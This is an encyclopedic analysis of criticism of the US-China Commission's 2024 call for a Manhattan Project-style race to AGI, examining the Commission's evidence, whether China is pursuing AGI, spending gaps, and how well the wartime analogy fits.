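# Criticism of the US-China Commission's call for a race with China to artificial general intelligence

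## The Commission's 2024 recommendation and the evidence it gave

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a bipartisan body that reports to the US Congress each year on the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in its November 2024 report was that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work.

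Critics asked whether the Commission had shown that China was racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also doubted that a program modeled on the Manhattan Project suits a technology built by competing companies, and some warned that declaring a race might start one. Only part of this criticism addresses the Commission's report directly. Many China specialists were objecting more generally to describing American and Chinese AI development as a contest in which the first to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage.

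### The Commission and how it made its report

Congress created the Commission in October 2000, around the time it granted China permanent normal trade relations. Until then, members had debated China's trade status every year and used the debate to air complaints about human rights, trade practices and security. Randall Schriver, a Republican appointee and former assistant secretary of defense, gave this history in Texas National Security Review's *25 Years of the US-China Commission* (2026), a recorded panel discussion. He repeated fellow commissioner Michael Kuiken's line that Congress set up the body because it trusted neither China nor the US administration. Schriver described the original members as extremely hawkish. In his view, the Commission's position has not changed since, and opinion elsewhere has moved towards it.

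The commission has twelve members, who serve two-year terms. The Republican and Democratic leaders in each chamber of Congress appoint three each, so each party fills six seats. Kuiken was national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, who later appointed him. Leland Miller, who runs the research firm China Beige Book, was appointed by the Republican Speaker Mike Johnson, according to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Some members have ties to technology companies. In 2024 Jacob Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, and the Hoover Institution now lists Kuiken as a member of an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.

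The Commission can only advise Congress, and its influence comes largely from agreement among its members. On the Texas National Security Review panel, Kuiken called this agreement the "secret sauce" because it lets a senator present a Commission idea on the floor as one that twelve appointees of all four congressional leaders have endorsed.

For its 2024 report, the Commission held six public hearings, heard 59 expert witnesses, took briefings from government agencies, and travelled to Taiwan and Japan. All twelve members voted to approve the report, as the chairman, Robin Cleveland, and the vice chair, Reva Price, told Congress in their letter at the front of USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report made 32 recommendations, and Cleveland (2024) said in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* that the commissioners had voted on which ten mattered most. The AGI proposal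 is listed first among those ten.

Only one of the six hearings had emerging technology as its main subject. The others dealt with consumer goods, China's regional military strategy, the Middle East, economic policy and stockpiling. Helberg gave an opening statement at the technology hearing on 1 February 2024, which is recorded in USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). The chapter containing the AGI proposal, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), draws on that hearing, consultations with experts and open sources.

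### What the Commission recommended

The Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for the purpose of "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". It then named two specific actions:

- Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign contracts lasting several years, and the money to go with it, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". The work should proceed at a pace and scale that fit "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership".
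- Congress should direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating", the top priority grade in the Pentagon's system for ordering supplies, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that the project "receives national priority".

The money would therefore go to companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and companies that own compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run them).

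The recommendation also defines AGI. It says the term generally means systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The journalist Garrison Lovely, who is not a China specialist, objected on the day the report came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He could not tell whether achieving AGI would mean matching a person or surpassing the best people.

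The two halves of the definition describe very different targets. A machine that equals an ordinary professional and one that outdoes every expert alive are possibly years apart, and the people running a programme to "acquire" AGI need to know which one ends the race. The estimate of how far ahead or behind China is would also depend on the answer. The two halves do not contradict each other, since a system that beat the sharpest minds at every task would satisfy both, but the first half would then be redundant.

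The Washington Times (2024) and MeriTalk both quoted the Commission as writing that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, so an early version of the text probably had a different verb from the one now in the published report. The Commission has kept the rest of the definition. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a Commission staff paper, repeated both halves of the definition and distinguished it from the official Chinese term often translated as AGI.

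### The argument behind it

The recommendation comes with no reasoning attached. Anyone who wants to judge it has to assemble the argument from the surrounding chapter and from what commissioners told reporters. It needs four premises:

1. China is racing to AGI.
2. Whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage.
3. A crash programme, meaning a state-led effort that concentrates money, people and equipment on one technical goal, is the way to be first.
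4. Declaring a race does not make the danger worse.

The Commission was most open about the lasting advantage it expected the leading country to gain. It wrote at the start of the USCC chapter that the country with the lead in key technologies, particularly those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power and enjoy the economic benefits far into the century. This claim is about technology in general, and the Commission did not argue that AGI rewards the first mover. Kuiken applied the claim to AGI in remarks that The Washington Times reported. He said the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first.

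The Commission recommended a crash programme without estimating its cost or comparing it with leaving the work to the companies already doing it. Some of its own material on China counts against such a programme. The Commission described inefficiencies as inherent in China's state-directed innovation. It also cited researchers who found that most of Beijing's guidance funds, which mix state and private capital to steer investment, fall short of their ambitions because of bureaucracy, poor management and weak market discipline. An American programme that worked through contracts with private firms might avoid these faults, but the Commission did not argue this.

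The recommendation depends on the implied claim that declaring a race adds no danger, but the Commission offered no support for this claim. Critics noted in particular that the recommendations omit AI safety. This is true of the six in the technology chapter, which cover AGI, biotechnology, imports of Chinese robots and energy equipment, connected devices, seats on company boards, and quantum technology. Lovely complained of a call for superintelligent AI "with no plan for how to control it".

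The chapter discusses safety elsewhere, in a box on diplomacy. The Commission noted there that China had attended the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and had met American officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. It judged this engagement "surface-level" and faulted Beijing for avoiding firm commitments on military AI. The box concerns whether China can be held to an agreement and does not address how an American project would keep its own system under control.

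Axios (2025) asked two commissioners about losing control of AGI. Kuiken said that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" which the country would have to confront. Asked about regulation, Schriver said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead. Both answers assume that the chief danger is a Chinese victory, and neither addresses the criticism that the race itself is dangerous.

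The recommendation assumes that China is racing to AGI, but implies this only through the word "racing", which presupposes an opponent. Helberg stated it outright when the report came out, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese "extremely seriously".

### Checking the evidence for a Chinese race

Lovely searched the report for the basis of Helberg's sentence and concluded that there was none. He wrote in Obsolete that the report mentioned AGI only a few times, always where the Commission was recommending that the United States race to build it. He had asked Helberg for comment but had not received an answer.

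The AI section of the USCC chapter, where evidence would most naturally appear, supports his claim. It runs from page 180 to page 206 and has about 250 endnotes, but it never uses the term AGI. The closest it comes is a footnote that cites an article on how China regulates "general-purpose artificial intelligence" to support a count of registered algorithms.

The section does contain a good deal about China's broader ambitions in AI. The Commission recounted how Google's AlphaGo beat China's best Go player in 2017, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment", and how two months later the government issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It cited an estimate that the state had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014. It counted about 50 Chinese companies developing AI models by June 2024, and reported that by some metrics the best models from Baidu and Zhipu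 were similar in quality to OpenAI's GPT-4. It also described at length the Chinese military's interest in AI for surveillance, targeting and propaganda.

Other findings in the same section are hard to reconcile with the idea that China is racing to build AGI. The Commission described China's record across the main parts of AI competition as "mixed success", with the United States ahead in advanced chips, compute and models. Industry insiders had told the New York Times that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years or more. Dozens of firms were duplicating one another's work, which is close to the opposite of a crash programme, and Baidu's chief executive complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them.

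Elsewhere in the chapter, the Commission cited Project 596, the Chinese crash programme that produced an atomic bomb in 1964, as an example of China's long history of state-led technology drives. It did not suggest that an equivalent programme for AGI exists.

All this is fair evidence that China wants to lead in AI and is spending heavily to do so, but it is weak evidence about AGI. A government can want better factories, better weapons and a larger share of the AI market without trying to build a system that outthinks every human. Lovely made the same distinction. He is right that the report contains no evidence for Helberg's claim about AGI, though that conclusion would be too strong if applied to AI competition in general, where the Commission had plenty of evidence to cite.

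Lovely's case against the Commission's technical competence is also mostly accurate. The chapter does refer to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed; ChatGPT was launched on a model called GPT-3.5. It also calls OpenAI, which is a company, "a closed model", and makes the garbled claim that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". The Commission made at least one error that Lovely did not list. It gave the total number of overseas data centre clusters as 81, but its figures for Huawei (33), Alibaba (28) and Tencent (22) add up to 83.

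He made mistakes of his own. He wrote that "ChatGPT-3" appears multiple times, but the AI section has it once. He put the report at 793 pages with 344 endnotes, but the technology chapter alone has 626 endnotes. The miscount does not weaken his argument, because the absence of a source on Chinese AGI work is, if anything, more striking in a report with that many notes.

Some readers thought the errors Lovely found were trivial, and he himself allowed that they might look like nitpicks. Correcting them all would not change the argument about China or its findings on chips, compute and models. The errors matter more for the recommendation, because they suggest that nobody who knew AI systems well did the final review of a text proposing a national effort to build the most advanced one possible.

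### The Commission's replies, and what they leave open

The Commission defended its choice in comments to The Washington Times (2025). It said that its members vote on recommendations in secret, but that AGI was without question at the top of their lists. It added that the panel had studied the Chinese Communist Party's actions before deciding that reaching AGI should be the top priority. These comments are good evidence that the proposal had wide support among the commissioners, but they do not identify which Chinese actions the commissioners had in mind.

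The Commission may have had classified evidence for its recommendation that does not appear in the public report. Cleveland and Price wrote in the USCC letter that the Commission had received classified and unclassified briefings, some from the intelligence community, and that it puts what it learns in the public report or, where appropriate, in a classified annex. The letter's examples of briefing topics include Taiwan, Hong Kong, Europe's views on China, and Chinese overhead surveillance. AI is not among them, although the list is plainly incomplete.

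Nobody without a clearance can rule this explanation out, but Kuiken's own account of how the idea arose counts against it. He told Axios that when he first put the proposal to his colleagues, he urged them to assume that they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and not to rely on the intelligence community to tell them "suddenly, one day" that China was further ahead than they had thought. This is an argument for acting before the evidence arrives, and it would have been an odd one to make if a briefing had already revealed a Chinese AGI project. Still, this is one commissioner's recollection, and the other eleven may have had different reasons for their votes.

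Kuiken's argument is in some ways better than Helberg's. It claims only that China might be racing and that the United States could find out too late, which is much harder to refute than the claim that China is racing. Events soon gave it some support. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reproduced OpenAI's advance in AI reasoning. According to The Washington Times, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company had told senior US officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up in about five months, and OpenAI had not expected the first company to catch up to be Chinese.

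That episode shows how fast a Chinese company could follow an American lead, but not that the Chinese state was trying to reach AGI first. A precautionary argument of this kind also relies more heavily on the other premises. The mere possibility of a Chinese race might justify a crash programme if the programme were cheap and harmless. But if declaring a race could provoke the effort it is meant to beat, acting on a false alarm risks serious harm, and it matters a great deal whether China is in fact racing.

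The report's lack of evidence does not settle whether China is racing to build AGI. Lovely said he was not denying that it is, but asked why the Commission had left out solid evidence if there was any. Luong, a member of the Commission's staff, has since given a different account of Chinese strategy from the one Helberg gave Reuters. Luong wrote in March 2026 that China's approach to AI leadership rests on adoption throughout the economy, not on a single breakthrough model.

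## Whether China is pursuing AGI

The phrase "racing to AGI" conflates three claims about China: that the government wants the country to lead the world in AI, that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and that the state is running a crash programme to build it first. Only a state programme would match the one the Commission proposed for the United States. There is ample evidence that the government wants to lead, and several company heads have publicly said AGI is their goal. There is little evidence of a state crash programme, and most of the specialists who have looked for one doubt that it exists.

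### The government's wish to lead

The 2024 report documented this ambition well, and official statements have since made it clearer. In March 2026 China's legislature passed a five-year plan that sets policy until 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, he noted the plan's military metaphors and its references to "fierce international competition".

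Most of China's targets for AI concern its use. The government's AI Plus initiative promotes AI in industry, research, education and public services. Its goal is to integrate AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that the head of the state planning agency cited a projection that AI-related output would pass 10 trillion yuan by the same year. China could reach both figures without anyone building AGI.

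Some coverage made the plan sound more like a crash programme for AI than it is. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that China was pledging "extraordinary measures" in its bid to lead in AI and other fields. In Euclera's English translation, the phrase is "unconventional measures" and applies to technologies where China's supply chains are weak: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears in the next section, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy.

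### The translation problem

Much of the dispute about official intentions concerns the meaning of one term, 通用人工智能. The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the other four mean "artificial intelligence". Translators can render the term as "artificial general intelligence" or as "general-purpose AI", a more modest idea that means a system able to handle many kinds of task, as a chatbot can and a face-recognition program cannot. Luong pointed out that the Chinese adjective comes before "artificial". According to Luong, official documents use the term for broadly capable systems and do not equate them with human intelligence, though such systems may match people in some or all areas.

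The ambiguity first mattered in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Politburo, the small group of officials at the top of the Communist Party, stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. China's top leaders had not used the term before. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, discussed the episode in a staged debate between a believer, who held that China was racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a sceptic.

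The believer argued that everyone was talking about AGI in 2023, so the leaders must have had human-level AI in mind, at least in part. The sceptic answered that party media usually explain a major announcement afterwards. A couple of months after the Politburo meeting, an article in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, referred to the meeting and distinguished specialised AI from general-purpose AI. It described general-purpose AI as systems that can do multiple tasks and said it was in its "early stages". The article is good evidence of what the leadership meant in 2023, and much better evidence than dictionary definitions.

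It does not show what officials think now. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory head who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the People's Daily that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". He called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between great powers. The term "strong AI" does not have the same double meaning. But Gao is a scientist writing under his own name, and his article is not a government programme.

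The disputed term appears again in the 2026 plan, in half a sentence. Euclera translates the passage as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* translates the term as "Artificial General Intelligence", while the writer Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, preferred "general-purpose AI". The plan's next sentence uses the same adjective to distinguish "general-purpose" large models from models for particular industries, which favours Costigan's reading. But China already has general-purpose models, so it would not need to explore pathways to them. The drafters probably meant something more advanced than today's systems, without committing themselves to a machine that equals a human being.

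Either way, the wording is cautious. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology research at the consultancy Trivium China, wrote in *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* that the plan's answer to whether China has an AGI agenda is "sort of". She took "exploring" as a sign that Beijing is not convinced that today's methods of scaling up models are the only route, and perhaps that it does not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. Costigan noted that the premier's 2026 work report, issued at the same time, does not mention AGI. She inferred that officials see it as a longer-term goal that belongs in a five-year plan but is not pressing enough for a one-year plan.

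### Looking for a crash programme

Budgets and hardware are better evidence of a crash programme than official wording. ChinaTalk's sceptic examined the Chinese efforts most likely to qualify as one. After the 2017 national AI plan, the government spent only about $300 million on an AI "megaproject", which funded dozens of small research projects. In a later funding round, the industry ministry listed AGI as a focus area, along with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects it described aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips each by 2025, about one per cent of the size of the 100,000-chip clusters American companies were then building.

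The AI Plus initiative also did not look like an AGI project. Early in 2025 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang, reportedly to discuss that year's work report. The report then repeated the previous year's commitment to AI Plus and added mentions of the wide application of large models and of phones and computers with built-in AI. Local governments in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong had announced AGI initiatives, but according to the sceptic the details were mostly about healthcare, government services, urban management and self-driving cars.

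In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, and its chairman called large models a pillar of national security. This is the strongest evidence offered by those who believe China is pursuing AGI. Sceptics respond that it averages $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year that the backers of Stargate, an American data centre project, intended to spend. The Chinese money also had to cover robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-altitude aviation. The bank did name computing centres as a priority, which supports the believers' case, but nobody had said how much they would get.

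ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic, especially on state policy. It found no central project and no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. When officials talked about AI, they usually meant things like industrial automation. ChinaTalk also thought the question was flawed because it treats company founders, investors and ministries as one actor. It assessed only China's intentions, not what China might be able to achieve. It said its view could change if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while changing their tone in public.

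The 2026 documents contain limited evidence that China is pursuing AGI. The five-year plan provides for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", which fall well short of an order to build them, and its section on brain science includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". The government is also taking more control over where data centres go, but in the DigiChina forum Schaefer said this was meant to stop local officials from wasting money on badly planned ones.

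China's public tone has not become that of a race either. Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. This is weak evidence, since a government that was racing would also have reason to say this at an international conference.

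Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve a wide range of sectors (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). He did describe "a Manhattan Project-like program", but one to build a largely self-sufficient chip supply chain. Huawei coordinates the factories and equipment makers, and the government supports the development of domestic chipmaking tools. Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more before 2023.

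China's chip programme shows that outsiders can detect a Chinese effort on this scale, and they have not detected an equivalent one for AGI. The chip programme could also be part of an effort to build AGI, since current methods would require the chips. But China also wants them for its economy and armed forces, so the programme would make sense even if China were not pursuing AGI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). They saw no sign that China was investing heavily in a Manhattan-type project and wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. They argued that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification. Like Chan, they criticised the race framing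 in general. They mentioned "commissions" that wanted an AGI Manhattan Project but did not examine the 2024 report.

### What the spending gap shows

In February 2025 Alibaba promised more than 380 billion yuan (about $52.4 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. According to ChinaTalk, this was the largest investment in AI infrastructure ever made by a private Chinese company. It averages about $17.5 billion a year, while in 2024 Google spent $52.6 billion and Amazon and Microsoft each spent more than $75 billion.

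Luong's paper for the Commission compares American and Chinese capital investment in AI. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, by Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion, a ratio of almost nine to one. Bank of America had put Chinese spending for the year at $98 billion, which would cut the ratio to about three and a half to one. The estimates for China differ widely, but the United States is far ahead on either. Chan told Congress that the same four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

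Limited spending on chips does not show that China isn't pursuing AGI, because Chinese companies are limited in what they can buy. American export controls block their access to the most advanced chips, and Chinese factories cannot yet make equivalents in large numbers. Chinese AI companies also have much less capital than their American rivals. ChinaTalk's believer argued that they would build the clusters if they had the chips. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) named export controls among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

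The sceptic replied that if someone with money had believed AGI was close, they would have pooled China's AI chips. China added an estimated one million or more in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but they went to many small sites and often stood underused. However, Schaefer described local governments racing to build data centres to meet official targets, often with little regard for demand. That alone could account for many of the idle chips, which weakens the sceptic's argument.

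Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a short article in which Chan made much the same case, offers better evidence that policy as well as scarcity holds China back. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that believed AGI was near, and that the first to reach it would win, would probably have bought every chip on offer. Beijing may expect a long race and be giving up some speed now for a supply that Washington cannot cut off, but that would still be a very different policy from a sprint.

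Chan attributed China's approach to both necessity and choice. He argued that Chinese developers are competing to make models cheaper to run, to get more people to use them, and to build them into cars, phones and robots.

### Companies that aim at AGI

Several important Chinese companies are indeed pursuing AGI. Liang has said of DeepSeek that "our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. In early 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's ultimate goal. Later that year he said AGI was a certainty and named artificial superintelligence as the goal beyond it.

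Wu's definition of AGI, AI that can perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities, is less demanding than the Commission's. He wanted AGI for commercial reasons, arguing that it would create the largest industry in the world because wages make up half of the world's economic output. Other company heads have been more doubtful. Baidu's Robin Li predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034, according to CNBC (2026). CNBC also suggested that opinion in the industry was shifting as Chinese companies hired people from Silicon Valley who brought its ideas with them. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, said he wanted to establish "a long-term AGI organization" in China at a June 2026 company event that local authorities had helped to organise.

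Matthew Johnson argued in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025) that it is a mistake to separate the companies' goals from the state's. In his account, the party-state now pursues both AGI and spreading AI through the economy as one state-directed project. Part of his case is weaker because it relies on policy documents that use 通用人工智能, which can mean either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI".

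The companies' finances give Johnson's view better support. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute were helping leading Chinese developers keep operating despite heavy losses. If the state funds companies whose founders want AGI, it is helping to fund AGI research, whatever its own reasons. Charles Sun of Yale described a looser arrangement in the DigiChina forum, in which the state rewards firms for following its priorities but does not direct them to build specific models.

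The House committees did not portray this support as a race to AGI. In their foreword, the two chairmen wrote that America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing used "stolen intelligence" to close the gap. They said China's strategy was to copy American models, offer the results cheaply, and make foreign users dependent on them. They also warned that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. The committees had received classified briefings and had no wish to play down the threat from China, so their account is significant evidence against a known AGI crash programme.

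### Other routes, and work out of sight

The argument from spending rests on the assumption that the way to AGI is to train ever larger language models. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have tracked other Chinese routes since at least 2022, and in December 2025 they published *China's Embodied AI: A Path to AGI*. Embodied AI means systems that sense and act in the physical world, such as robots. A language model interprets what the robot sees and hears, breaks a task into steps and turns them into movements. The system then uses the results to improve its representation of how the world behaves. Supporters hope that enough such experience could produce general intelligence without the enormous training runs American companies rely on.

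Luong's paper, *Two Loops*, drew on this work and shows how far the Commission's staff have moved towards the critics, although a staff paper does not commit the commissioners. Luong identified the spread of AI through the economy as the "central organizing principle" of Chinese policy, which is largely consistent with Chan's view and the Wire China essay. But Luong called it an open question whether China prefers this strategy or has adapted to a lack of chips. *Two Loops* also warned that Washington pays too little attention to embodied AI as an alternative path to AGI, one that Chinese policy supports and export controls barely affect.

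If Hannas and his colleagues are right about the route, China could be pursuing AGI seriously while spending a fraction of what American companies spend. This possibility is a real gap in the sceptics' case. Still, the activity they document looks like a research field, not a crash programme. Tsinghua University, the leading Chinese institution, published 43 papers on embodied AI between 2022 and September 2025. It is also unclear whether the route works. ChinaTalk's sceptic remarked that many earlier AI research agendas would have led to AGI but did not work.

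Kuiken assumes the worst whichever route China might take to AGI. In May 2025 he said that the Chinese were doing better than Americans thought, and added, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025). That assumption is not evidence, since it would fit a lack of visible AGI work just as well as a sudden breakthrough. Chinese companies have so far been unusually open. They publish the weights of most of their leading models, along with technical reports. Chan noted that American researchers recognise real innovations in those reports. A secret project that used today's methods would also need many advanced chips, and China is short of them. A small programme on brain-inspired or embodied AI would be easier to hide.

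This openness may not last. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The House committees cited reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Chinese laboratory leaders said in July that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Asia Society nonetheless thought the commitment to open models was less durable than the laboratories believed.

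If China's best models were no longer released openly, outside specialists would lose much of the evidence on which they base their doubts that China is pursuing AGI, and Kuiken's assumption would be harder to dismiss. The change would not show that China had started an AGI programme, though. Companies may want to charge for their models, as American ones do, and the government may want to stop know-how from leaking abroad.

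## Whether the Manhattan Project is a fitting model

Even if China were racing to AGI, it would not follow that the United States should respond with a crash programme, or that it should copy the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The Commission did not explain why it chose that model.

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 for the American government, which was its only customer and paid for everything. General Leslie Groves directed it centrally and decided which methods of making bomb fuel to pursue. He kept it so secret that most of the workforce did not know what they were making. Nobody could sell the product, so no private investor would have financed it. Everyone in charge also knew that success meant a working bomb, and a test device exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

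### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

AI development has almost none of these features of the Manhattan Project. Rival companies build frontier models, sell access to the public, and fund the work with money from investors and their other businesses. By the estimate Luong cited, four American companies invested $350 billion in 2025, which is roughly ten times the cost of the whole wartime project in today's money. The US government had to pay for the bomb because nobody else would, a reason that does not apply to AI.

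AGI also has no equivalent of the desert test, since neither the Commission nor AI researchers have settled on a single standard for it.

Groves tried to keep his methods secret, though Soviet spies penetrated the project. AI methods often spread openly. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large open-weight models that use the mixture-of-experts design, which saves computing power by running only the relevant parts of a model. The design, which DeepSeek did not invent, is now standard in leading models. Methods also spread against their owners' wishes. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee, for example, described Chinese copying of American models. A programme that reached AGI through companies like these would struggle to prevent others from acquiring it.

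The comparison works better for costs and materials. Training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, requires enormous spending on facilities before it produces results. The wartime project was so short of copper that it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury for its magnets, and AI companies now compete for advanced chips and electricity. The military stakes are real too. The Commission's 2026 report found that China's army was trying to get Nvidia's most advanced chips to build AI for war, according to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026).

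China's AI industry fits the wartime model no better than America's does. Lin (2026) argued in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces drive it as much as state direction does. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Companies poach one another's researchers with offers worth millions. More than thirty provincial governments finance competing AI companies, and Anhui's development plan gives regional competition, not national security, as its reason for investing.

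Lin was criticising a general assumption in Washington, not the Commission's report. His evidence does not show that the Chinese state is weak, since the provinces are part of the state and their money keeps many of these companies going. But thirty governments backing rival companies are not a centrally directed project. The Chinese effort that does resemble one is in chipmaking, as Chan (2026) told Congress.

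### A procurement policy under a famous name

Both specific actions the Commission proposed deal with costs and materials, where the comparison with the Manhattan Project is soundest. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, which makes it hard for them to promise a company steady business. With multiyear authority, the government could commit to buying computing power or AI services for several years. A company could then borrow against that commitment to build a data centre.

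The DX rating would have changed which orders suppliers fill first. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can attach a priority rating to a purchase. Most military orders carry the lower rating, DO, which puts them ahead of ordinary commercial orders. A DX order goes ahead of both. The supplier must normally accept it, delay other customers' orders if necessary, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. In 2007 the Pentagon used the rating to speed up production of mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq.

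The DX rating is the part of the proposal most like the wartime project, since Groves had the right to use the top priority rating of his day. But Groves was buying for one project, while the Commission wanted the rating for AI supplies in general, which could include chips, memory, cooling equipment and electrical transformers. If every AI company had DX orders, they would still compete with one another for the same supplies, while power utilities and other parts of the armed forces waited longer. The rating would also help least with advanced chips, the scarcest item, because most of them come from Taiwan, where American priority orders have no legal force.

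Neither action would have created a laboratory, a director, a secret site or a government-owned product. Together they amount to a procurement policy, though the Commission may have had more in mind, since it described them as "among" the actions it recommended. One commissioner, Helberg, gave an even more modest example of a public-private partnership. According to ThePrint, he suggested that the government could speed up permits for data centres, because energy infrastructure was a bottleneck in training large models. Faster permits may well be useful, but they do not require a Manhattan Project.

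Kuiken answered a version of this objection in February 2025, when Axios asked him what the project would involve. He said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He argued that such contracts were not unusual, because the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had both been "contracts with industry".

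He is right about the history. The chemical company DuPont built the wartime plutonium plant, and NASA spent most of Apollo's budget on contractors. In both cases, though, the government decided what it wanted, was the only buyer, and owned the result. An AI company working under the Commission's plan would presumably own its model and continue selling it to other customers.

Apollo is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project in that NASA worked in public. But both projects had goals that were easier to check than AGI. President Kennedy's was to land a man on the moon and return him safely by the end of the decade. Kuiken's answer should reassure anyone who feared that the government would take over the AI laboratories, but it doesn't explain what federal contracts would achieve that the companies' own spending does not.

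Schriver, the other commissioner in the interview, said the administration wanted to "unleash the great minds of the country" and the companies working on AI. He also thought the news of DeepSeek's advances was well timed, because the administration was considering tighter export controls. Those controls are a way to stay ahead without a crash programme.

### Invention and diffusion

A crash programme to reach AGI first makes most sense if being first matters more than putting the technology to use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues the opposite about technologies with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity and computers. He holds that countries gain lasting power more from the spread of such technologies into everyday use than from inventing them or dominating the industries that make them.

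Ding argues from history that training people to use AI would do more for American power than winning a race to build the best model. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economic power by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. It could do so because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the 1980s Japan overtook American companies in parts of the electronics industry, yet the United States gained more from computers because more of its businesses adopted them.

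In a paper for the Commission, Luong applied similar reasoning to the present, warning that American companies could stay slightly ahead in capability but lose the competition for users worldwide, and with it the ability to set technical standards. Developers had already made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also warned against fixating on what gives the United States its lead today, and raised the question of how AI would spread as companies and governments pursue competing interests.

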